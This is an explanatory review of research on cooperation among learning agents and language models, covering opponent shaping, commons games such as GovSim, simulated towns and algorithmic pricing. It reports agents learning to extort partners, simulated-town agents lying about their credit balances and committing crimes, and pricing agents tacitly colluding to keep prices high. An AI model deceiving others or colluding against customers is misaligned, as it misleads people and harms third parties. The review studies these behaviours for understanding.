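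Foerster and colleagues then tried a game in which cooperating takes more than one move. A red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each gets a point for any coin, but loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, which gives an average score of zero. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. The share fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the partner's strategy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters. Agents with different owners would normally have to rely on such estimates.

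### Later methods for shaping a partner's learning

LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each tries to shape the other's learning without allowing for the other doing the same. As a result, they may move away from a pair of strategies that ordinary learners would have settled on.

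Cooperation also depends on the learning speed each agent assumes for the other. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports 100 runs of LOLA agents for each of several assumed speeds. When the agents assumed a speed far below the real one, they always ended up defecting, as ordinary learners would. Mutual cooperation was almost certain when the assumed speed was about three times the real one. A designer who knows the partner's learning method can adjust the assumed speed, but in an open system the partner may use any method or may not be learning at all.

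Some later methods still calculate the partner's next learning step. Others avoid this by having one agent learn slowly while its partners learn quickly, so that the slow learner can see how its behaviour changes them over many steps. But the designer must decide in advance which agents learn slowly and which learn quickly.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the need for these assigned roles. Their agents use sequence models, neural networks that take the whole history of the game as input. In training, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five randomly chosen probabilities. The agents did not know which kind of partner they had, so to score well they had to work out the partner's strategy from the first moves and adapt during the same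 100-round game, without changing their networks' weights.

Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms the researchers tried. The agents ended up defecting when the researchers told them who their partner was, or trained them only against another learner. Cooperation therefore depended on both training with varied partners and having to infer who each partner was.

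The researchers explain the result in terms of extortion, which here means inducing a partner to cooperate while taking the larger share of the gains. They tested the explanation in three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify each one during the game and play the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that always looks for the best reply will accept an unfair deal if the alternative is worse.
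3. They let two such extorting agents play and learn together. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within single games and then, as training continued, in the strategies that they had learned.

The players reach this result without access to their partner's parameters or a built-in theory of how the partner learns. However, the experiments covered only one game, with two players and two possible moves, and the designers chose the mix of training partners. The experiments do not show how varied the partners would have to be in a more complicated setting. Similar learning can also harm outsiders, as when retaliation between competing sellers keeps prices high.

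### Language models and four ways to sustain cooperation

Changing the learning method helps only if the agents' owners adopt the new one. A designer can instead change the game so that cooperation is in each player's interest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such changes using language models, which can follow new rules from a written description.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points in four games:

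- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation brought 2 points each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 3 and its victim nothing.
- In the public goods game, three players chose whether to contribute to a common fund.
- In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the return.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differed, the player with the lower one received that price plus $2, and the other received it minus $2, so undercutting the other by a dollar always paid.

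Played once without any changes, these games led to almost constant defection, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated.

The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, they got new partners in each round and saw records of their partners' earlier games. In one version, the records also covered the games of those partners' past partners.

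Mediation lets players delegate their decision to a program, the mediator, whose plan everyone knows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating too brings 2 points, while defecting brings only 1. If the other player does not delegate, delegating is no worse than defecting.

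A contract makes payments between the players depend on their moves. Suppose a lone defector has to pay the other player 2 points. The defector then keeps 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of nothing. Each player now gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other player does.

The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. The table gives their average payoffs over all four games, on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the payoffs after a simulation of selection, in which models with higher scores became more common:

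| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners** | 0.23 | not measured |
| **Reputation, partners only** | 0.32 | not measured |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms, though for the simpler form of reputation the proof uses a weaker kind of equilibrium. Defection by everyone also remains an equilibrium under all of them, so the theory could not predict the large differences in the table.

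Reputation failed partly because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. This gave the models little reason to build a good reputation. More information about past partners made the results worse.

Contracts and mediators did better because a single good proposal was often enough. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval in 70% to 90% of cases. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available, which lowered mediation's average. Contracts had a different weakness, because moving points from one player to another left payoffs uneven. The Gemini model without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56.

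Both mechanisms also need an outside party: a mediator that everyone trusts, or an authority that enforces payments. Repetition needs neither, but it recovered only 59% of the possible gain in the mixed population. This rose to 99% after selection had made the less successful models rarer. That simulation changed only how common the six models were, so it does not show whether cooperation would survive if their developers trained new models to exploit the old ones.

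## Learning agents that share a limited resource

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are the same in every round, but when agents share a fishery, a computer network or a budget, what they take now also determines how much they can share later. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin called the overuse of such resources the tragedy of the commons.

A lake with five fishers is a simple example. It holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. The fishers take their catch at the start of each month, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. If S is the stock at the start of a month and c the total catch, the stock a month later is the smaller of 100 and 2(S − c). A total catch of 50 leaves 50, which grow back to 100, so each fisher can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. A slightly larger catch empties the lake:

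| Start of month | Stock if they catch 50 | Stock if they catch 51 | Stock if they catch 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **2** | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| **3** | 100 | 94 | 70 |
| **4** | 100 | 86 | 30 |
| **5** | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| **6** | 100 | 38 | 0 |
| **7** | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the fishers catch 51 tonnes a month, the lake is 2 tonnes below capacity after the first month. Each month after that, the shortfall doubles and grows by another 2 tonnes. The fishers catch 293 tonnes before the lake is empty, compared with 600 tonnes in a year at the sustainable rate. They get little warning, because the lake is still 86% full after three months.

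Each fisher nevertheless gains by taking more. If one fisher takes an extra tonne this month, the group must catch two tonnes less next month to refill the lake. If all five cut back equally, each gives up 0.4 tonnes, so the fisher who took the extra tonne is 0.6 tonnes better off, while the other four lose 1.6 tonnes between them. But if all five take an extra tonne, each gains one tonne now and gives up two next month.

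### Cooperation as a course of action

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move, but a fisher who wants to preserve the lake has to hold back month after month, and can hold back a little or a lot. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a class of games with this feature, called sequential social dilemmas. Agents in these games take many small actions, such as stepping forward or turning, and only their behaviour as a whole counts as cooperating or defecting.

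To check that a game is a dilemma, the researchers train some agents under conditions that make them cooperative and others under conditions that make them selfish. They let these agents play one another and enter the average scores in a payoff table. As in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation must score higher than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other. Agents must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, if exploiting a cooperator scores higher than cooperating with it, or fear, if mutual defection scores higher than being exploited.

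In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam. An apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set time. An agent hit twice by the beam disappears for a while, which leaves all the apples to the other. Hitting the other agent earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to compete for apples.

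The agents learned separately over 40 million steps. They seldom fired when apples grew back quickly, but became much more aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the opponent for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and any later change in the rate of firing was almost always an increase.

A second game, Wolfpack, rewards joint hunting. When one of two wolves catches the prey, both score if the other is close by. The wolves hunted together more often when the reward for a joint capture was larger or when a partner could score from further away.

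Agents with larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, fired more often in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. In Gathering, collecting apples is easy to learn, while hitting a moving opponent takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting together is the harder behaviour. Yet both games produce payoff tables of the prisoner's dilemma type, so a designer cannot predict from the table alone whether more capable agents will cooperate more.

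### Harvest, Cleanup and unequal rewards

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, studied groups of five agents in two games in which selfish behaviour brings immediate rewards but does harm later. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. If the agents pick every apple in an area, none grow there again. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from a water supply some distance from the orchard. Cleaning brings no reward, so each agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean. In both games, an apple is worth 1 point and agents can fine each other with a beam.

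Ordinary learning agents did badly in both. Rewarding every agent for the group's total does not reliably fix this, because some agents may learn to do nothing while the rest do the work. The same credit assignment problem affected teams of different robots.

The researchers instead borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal rewards. If agent i earns rᵢ in a group of n, the learning algorithm treats its reward as

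Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(n − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(n − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The second term lowers an agent's reward when others earn more, a simple version of envy. The third lowers it when the agent earns more than others, which resembles guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if one agent has 10 points and the other four have 6 each, guilt reduces the leader's reward only from 10 to 9.8, while envy reduces each of the others' from 6 to 1. Since agents rarely collect apples at the same moment, the researchers compared running totals in which older apples count for less.

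Guilt helped most in Cleanup, but only if enough agents had it. Envy did not increase cooperation there. In Harvest, envy was much more effective than guilt, and one envious agent among five was enough to make a difference. The envious agent fined agents that took too many apples, so even agents without envy had a reason to take fewer.

The guilt and envy terms both work by making the consequences of overharvesting arrive sooner. An agent that strips an area gets its apples now, but the shortage comes hundreds of steps later, so the agent can't easily connect the two. Guilt and fines from envious neighbours lower its reward as soon as it overharvests and gets ahead of the others. However, someone has to build these terms into the agents. An owner who cares only about their own agent's apples has little reason to add guilt, since the benefits go largely to others.

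Cooperation learned in training may also depend on the group's particular members. In Cleanup, two agents might learn to clean while three learn to pick apples. The group does well, but if one picker joins four pickers from other groups, nobody cleans and they get no apples. Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind released in 2021, therefore takes some agents from a population trained in a game and places them among agents trained separately. In some tests the transferred agents are the minority and have to adapt to an existing convention. In others they are the majority and have to cope with a few outsiders who may exploit them.

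### Language models at the lake

Language models can play a game without being trained on it, because they can read its rules. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests them on the lake from the opening example, in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model, privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. A run lasts up to 12 months, but ends early if the stock falls below 5 tonnes. In two other versions, the agents are shepherds sharing a pasture or factory owners polluting a river. The instructions explain the rules without encouraging either greed or restraint.

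Most of the 15 models failed to preserve the resource for the full 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47%, GPT-4-turbo with 40% and Qwen-110B with 20%. Smaller models such as Llama-3-8B never preserved it beyond the first month.

For the four best models, removing the conversations increased overuse by about 22%. Talk alone does little in a social dilemma, but these agents met every month and could see who had broken an agreement. They also had to find the right limit, which is partly a coordination problem. In most conversations they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. No model chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time when it had to choose on its own.

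The researchers suspected that the models failed to foresee what would happen if everyone acted as they did, so they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. Survival rose by four months on average. The sentence applies an old moral test, "What if everybody does that?", but it also gives the sustainable amount, already calculated for the current stock, so some of the improvement may have come from having the answer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that large models could cooperate with or without the added sentence.

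### Hundreds of agents and their users

A real commons can have hundreds of users who never talk to each other. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of programs that collect training data for language models, which have already overloaded small code-hosting websites. To reduce the computing needed to study large groups, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in advance, first in words and then as code. Half the instructions asked for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one. The models wrote 9,216 strategies for three games of 20 rounds, in which agents could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones.

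In one game, which resembles the lake, the stock recovers fully if everyone holds back and is gone after one round if everyone takes the maximum. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies did well in any mixture of selfish and group-minded agents. In groups of 64, they achieved only half the possible welfare even when all 64 agents were group-minded, a problem that a developer who tested only groups of four would have missed.

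The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant running on one of the models with one of the two attitudes. After every few games, each user compared results with a randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations. Welfare is on a scale from the worst possible total to the best:

| Game | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 4: group-minded users | Groups of 64: welfare | Groups of 64: group-minded users |
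|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared resource** | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |
| **Public goods** | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| **Avoiding a disaster** | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |

In the public goods game, cooperation is easier in small groups. Each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it to a fund, which the game doubles and divides equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets half a point back and so loses 0.5 points. In a group of 64, the loss is 0.97 points. Chance also favours cooperation in small groups. If half the players are group-minded, about one in 16 random groups of four consists only of such players, while a group of 64 practically never does. Such groups of four earn a lot, which encourages others to copy their members.

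Each user in this simulation copied whatever seemed to work, which in large groups was usually a selfish assistant. This led to a bad outcome that no user wanted. Real users may be slower to switch and may care about more than their own payoff, so the result indicates a possible direction of change rather than predicting what will happen.

### Fair shares at any level of risk

Cooperation can also go wrong when agents contribute too readily. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each. Each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep their remaining units. Otherwise, a disaster destroys all their savings with a known probability p.

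If every player contributes a fair share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each can expect 40(1 − p) units, where p is the risk of losing everything. That is 36 units at a risk of 10%, so the group does best to contribute nothing, but only 4 at 90%, so the group should meet the target. The two payoffs are equal at a risk of 50%.

The table shows the average contribution when all six players ran on the same model. In the last three columns, neutral wording replaced terms such as "climate account", and the instructions added that only the player's own final payoff mattered:

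| Model | Usual prompt, no risk | Usual prompt, 10% and 90% risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
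| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the usual prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk and so nothing to protect. Most contributed about the same amount at every risk level above zero. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

Always contributing the fair share works well at high risk if every player does it. Six Gemini players contributed almost exactly 2 units each per round and always reached the target. But Qwen players usually contributed nothing in the last round. When one of them joined five Gemini players, the pool often ended at 118, short of the target, and the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok players could make up the shortfall because they contributed more than they needed to.

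Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection among the models. Selection favoured Qwen in a population of only six agents, all in one game, because whoever contributes least always ends up ahead of the others in the same game, even if the group fails. In a population of 30, drawn at random into groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents in successful groups could outperform agents in failed ones. Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups that share a resource, whereas Huynh and colleagues kept the groups at six and enlarged only the pool of possible members, so the two results do not contradict each other.

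### Simulated societies

The company Emergence AI gave its agents far more freedom in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). Ten agents live in a virtual town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools for activities such as working, talking and voting. They need energy to survive and credits to get it. A constitution forbids theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents have tools for committing several of these crimes. A proposal becomes law if 70% of the voters present approve it. Four towns each ran on a different model, and a fifth ran on a mixture of the four.

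In the town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived without committing a crime. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. All ten agents in the Gemini 3 Flash town also survived, but attacks and arson continued to the end. The agents in the Grok 4.1 Fast town all died within four days, after 183 crimes by Fortune's (2026) count. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they never voted, hardly coordinated, and all died. A society can therefore fail with little conflict if its members do not organise what they need.

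The researchers compared what agents said with their account balances and confirmed 18 cases of deception in the stable Claude community, more than in any other town. In almost all of these cases, an agent asked others for credits, claiming to have none left when it still had some.

In the mixed town, only three agents survived. Two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 recorded crimes. Crimes made up 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions there, compared with 4.6% in their own town, so the other agents in a town can affect an agent's behaviour as much as its model does.

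Akkil and colleagues report only one run per town in detail, though they say repeated runs ended in broadly the same way. They also used inexpensive models and warn against treating the results as a ranking. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt a smaller version of the town with a different Grok model. Their three runs under the original rules ended with two to seven survivors and 0 to 33 crimes, so a single run can easily mislead.

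### Ostrom's conditions

People have managed some commons successfully for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared lasting cases, such as Swiss alpine pastures and Spanish irrigation systems, with others that failed. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* sets out eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. Users know who may use the resource, and the rules suit local conditions. Most of those affected can help to change the rules. Someone accountable to the users monitors the resource and their behaviour, and penalties start small and increase with repeated offences. Users can settle disputes with little effort or expense. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise, and large systems consist of smaller ones.

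GovSim illustrates the first condition. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months, and then a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In at least one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but they could not exclude it.

A fair share that stays the same whatever the risk fails the second condition, because the rule does not suit the circumstances. At the lake, a sustainable limit has to fall with the stock. The sentence added in GovSim adjusted the limit this way by giving the agents a new figure each month.

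In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested whether letting users make their own rules helps. Five agents at the lake each needed 7 tonnes a month to avoid starving. They could propose laws written as short programs and pass them by majority vote. Across eight models, the share of runs in which the community lasted 12 months without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% when agents could make laws. This difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than the size of the difference suggests.

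Laws did not help when the lake shrank until it could yield only 28 tonnes a month, 7 less than the agents needed. Only 2.5% of these communities survived intact. The agents often proposed to expel a member, which would have reduced demand to 28 tonnes, but they nearly always voted against it. In a separate test, Rehm found that the same law received 8% of the votes when the preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% when the removal would come only in a later crisis. A common reserve of 100 tonnes helped more than the right to make laws, raising survival to 27.5%, usually with all five members still in the group.

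Monitoring may explain part of the difference between GovSim and the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied. In GovSim, everyone saw each agent's catch, whereas agents in the large groups were anonymous and could not tell who was taking too much. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) varied what agents knew in a game where players share a biosphere but can attack one another. Agents that could see their neighbours' resources attacked more often, yet preserved more of the biosphere. Telling agents how much of the biosphere remained also reduced depletion.

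Penalties worked in Harvest, where envious agents fined those that took too much. Language models seem less likely to impose penalties. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models built for step-by-step reasoning avoided paying to punish others and contributed less. This fits the results of CoopEval, where contracts that automatically imposed payments sustained more cooperation than repeated play did. In Emergence World, agents could report crimes, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that the reports had no effect.

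The Claude town still had no crime. Ostrom's conditions explain how people can share a resource even though each is tempted to take more. Agents that do not act on that temptation can manage without monitoring or penalties, but they have little protection against a partner that takes more.

### Reasoning, habit or a familiar problem

Agents that preserve a resource may have worked out the consequences of their actions, or they may be following a habit from training. They may also recognise the tragedy of the commons, which their training texts must have described many times. These three causes can produce the same behaviour in a standard test but lead to different behaviour when the conditions change.

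Some results suggest that better reasoning helps agents preserve a shared resource. In GovSim, models that were better at calculating the sustainable catch and predicting what others would take also preserved the resource for longer. In Rehm's shrinking lake, allowing the models to reason at length raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%. All 11 successful communities had reduced their membership, which is the right answer if the lake cannot feed everyone. But an agent that reasons well may also work out that it can gain if others hold back and it does not. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which reviews experiments on public goods and coordination, concludes that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

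The disaster game is the best evidence for habit. Contributing when there is no risk cannot benefit anyone, so neither caution nor concern for the group can explain it. Huynh and colleagues also asked the models separately whether contributing or keeping the money would pay better. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but contributed about the same amount whatever the risk. When five scripted partners contributed nothing, Qwen and Grok each put in 11 or 12 more units on average after the target had become impossible to reach. The game did not display the pool, so mistakes in adding it up may explain part of this.

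Instructions can weaken the habit. When told that only its own payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk, much as a calculating player would. Under the same instruction, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing at zero risk but still gave a full share at 10% risk.

It is harder to rule out that the models recognised the games. The usual prompt in the disaster game called it a collective-risk social dilemma, but most models still contributed at zero risk after the researchers removed the name, so the label was not necessary for that behaviour. In GovSim, the models did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, although all three follow the same equations. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because it involves only fish, while the others involve two quantities. But overfishing is also a standard textbook example,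 so the models' familiarity with it could also explain the difference.

A test could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the lake story but changing the numbers. If the stock grew by only half each month instead of doubling, the group could sustainably take no more than about 33 tonnes a month, or about 6 each. Agents that calculated the limit would catch less, while agents that repeated the familiar 10 tonnes each would empty the lake in the third month.

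## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Fishers who limit their catch preserve the lake for everyone who depends on it. Sellers also gain if they all refrain from undercutting one another, but their customers then pay more. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, and tacit collusion when they do so without any agreement. Whether programs can learn tacit collusion has become a practical question, because many companies no longer set their prices by hand. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

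### The gain from undercutting

The market that Calvano and colleagues simulated is simple enough to work through, scaled here to 100 potential sales per round. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units, where the 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy neither product. Three pairs of prices show the conflict:

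| Prices | Units sold | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| **Both $1.47** | 47.2 each | $22.2 each |
| **Both $1.92** | 36.7 each | $33.7 each |
| **$1.66 and $1.92** | 62.1 and 22.0 | $41.0 and $20.2 |

The competitive price is $1.47, the equilibrium of a single round. It is above cost because the products differ, so a slightly higher price does not drive away all the customers. A single owner of both products would charge $1.92, which maximizes their combined profit. But if two sellers both charge $1.92, either can raise its own profit from $33.7 to $41.0 by cutting its price to $1.66. The other then has reason to cut its price too, and further rounds of undercutting lead back to $1.47.

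As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can make undercutting unprofitable. A seller that undercuts earns an extra $7.3 once, but loses $11.5 in every later round if the price returns permanently to $1.47. The threat is therefore enough if sellers value next round's profit at least about 40% as much as this round's.

At $1.92, the two sellers together earn $23 more per round than at the competitive price. The customers who still buy pay $33 more in total, and the sellers make about 21 fewer sales. Customers therefore lose more than the sellers gain.

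### Two programs learning by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. The programs could choose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the joint-profit price. A situation consisted of the two prices from the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 table entries, each an estimate of the total profit that a price will eventually bring. After every round, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

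new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

α determines how fast the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives to the next round's profit. The last term lets the table reflect delayed consequences, such as a price cut that raises profit now but leads to a price war. At first the programs set prices at random. Over time they experiment less and choose the price with the highest entry more often.

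The programs started with no information about the market, could not communicate, and had no instructions to collude. The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each of 10,000 combinations of learning speed and amount of experimentation. They considered learning complete when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. With settings in the middle of the range, this took 850,000 rounds on average.

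Nearly all the runs reached this point, with prices almost always above the competitive level. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the profit at the joint-profit price, average profits ranged from 70% to 90% across settings. At 85%, each seller in the example would earn about $32 per round instead of $22.

### The forced price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program may charge too much only because it has not learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 experiment in which Q-learning programs restricted their output. They restricted it even more when they had no memory of past actions and so could not punish one another.

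To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers waited until the programs had finished learning, then forced one to cut its price for one round to the level with the highest immediate profit. After that, both programs set prices as they had learned to. If the high prices had been a mistake, the cut should have been profitable. Instead, the other program cut its own price in the next round. Both then raised their prices gradually, in most cases returning to the old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the first program lost more from the retaliation than it had gained from the cut.

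The sizes of the price changes also suggest punishment. When both programs had been charging $1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other typically responded with about $1.54, however large the forced cut was. After a small cut, both programs went below the forced price in the next round, which would not happen if they were simply drifting back to their usual prices.

Like tit for tat, the programs punished a price cut and then resumed cooperation. They never learned to retaliate permanently. During training, each occasionally tried a low price at random, and permanent retaliation would have trapped both in a price war.

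Two further checks support this interpretation. When the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profits, retaliation could not deter them, and they set nearly competitive prices. In the most closely studied setting, each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's in about half the runs, and on average the programs missed only 0.2% of the profit they could have earned.

### Slow learning and changing partners

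Such programs may learn too slowly to matter in practice. If each round lasted five minutes, 850,000 rounds would take about eight years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier and that companies could train their programs in simulation first.

However, training with one partner is of limited use with another. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to slightly below 85% in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance could therefore speed up collusion, but the programs would still have to adapt to each other in the real market.

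Less favourable conditions reduced collusion without eliminating it. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When one seller entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60%, and the programs often punished price cuts too little. The researchers tested these complications separately, but a real market can have several at once. They also left open whether programs that learn in very different ways would coordinate as easily.

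According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the stability of high prices in such experiments also depends on the timing of price changes and on what the programs can observe. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) write in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that competitors can easily exploit the older learning programs. They also cite a study in which John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes substantially changed the outcome by telling Q-learning programs that lower prices increase sales.

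### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German rules require stations to disclose their prices, so the software can monitor competitors almost perfectly.

The stations did not announce when they adopted pricing programs, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*) looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Two of the researchers describe the method in a separate article (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). The team tracked how often each station changed its price and how it responded to competitors, crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four patterns changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred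 in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, assuming that headquarters encouraged or subsidised it. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely helped stations judge what their customers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where no station had adopted it, while a 2020 version of the study reported 28% for markets with two stations. After adoption, stations in these markets were more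 likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. The faster matching came with higher margins, which fits the idea that it deterred price cuts, although fast matching can also be a sign of competition.

The study shows that higher margins can also occur outside the laboratory, but it cannot establish the mechanism as clearly as a forced price cut can. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software, and they did not know whether neighbouring stations used the same product. A shared supplier could have coordinated their prices, which would be a different problem from separate programs learning to cooperate. Clark and Ershov also stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

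### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market as the Q-learning programs. Each agent received prices from up to 100 past rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next decision. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion, explain how demand worked or reveal that the competitor was a program.

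The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds each. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first produced higher prices and nearly the maximum joint profit. When an agent with the first set competed against an agent with the second, both charged more than the competitive price, and the agent with the second set earned more. An owner could therefore gain from an agent that undercuts more readily, provided the competitor's agent does not retaliate.

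In February 2026, agents running on a newer model, GPT-5.2, showed the same behaviour. With the first instructions, they charged an average of 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a joint-profit price of 1.92. Their profit gain was 43%, well below that of the Q-learning programs, but they needed only 300 rounds.

Some agents wrote concerns about price wars in their notes. To test whether these concerns affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the difference between cost and the joint-profit price. Inserting a plan to undercut lowered it by almost the same amount. The researchers also erased the agents' other notes in both cases, but the opposite effects suggest that the plan's content mattered.

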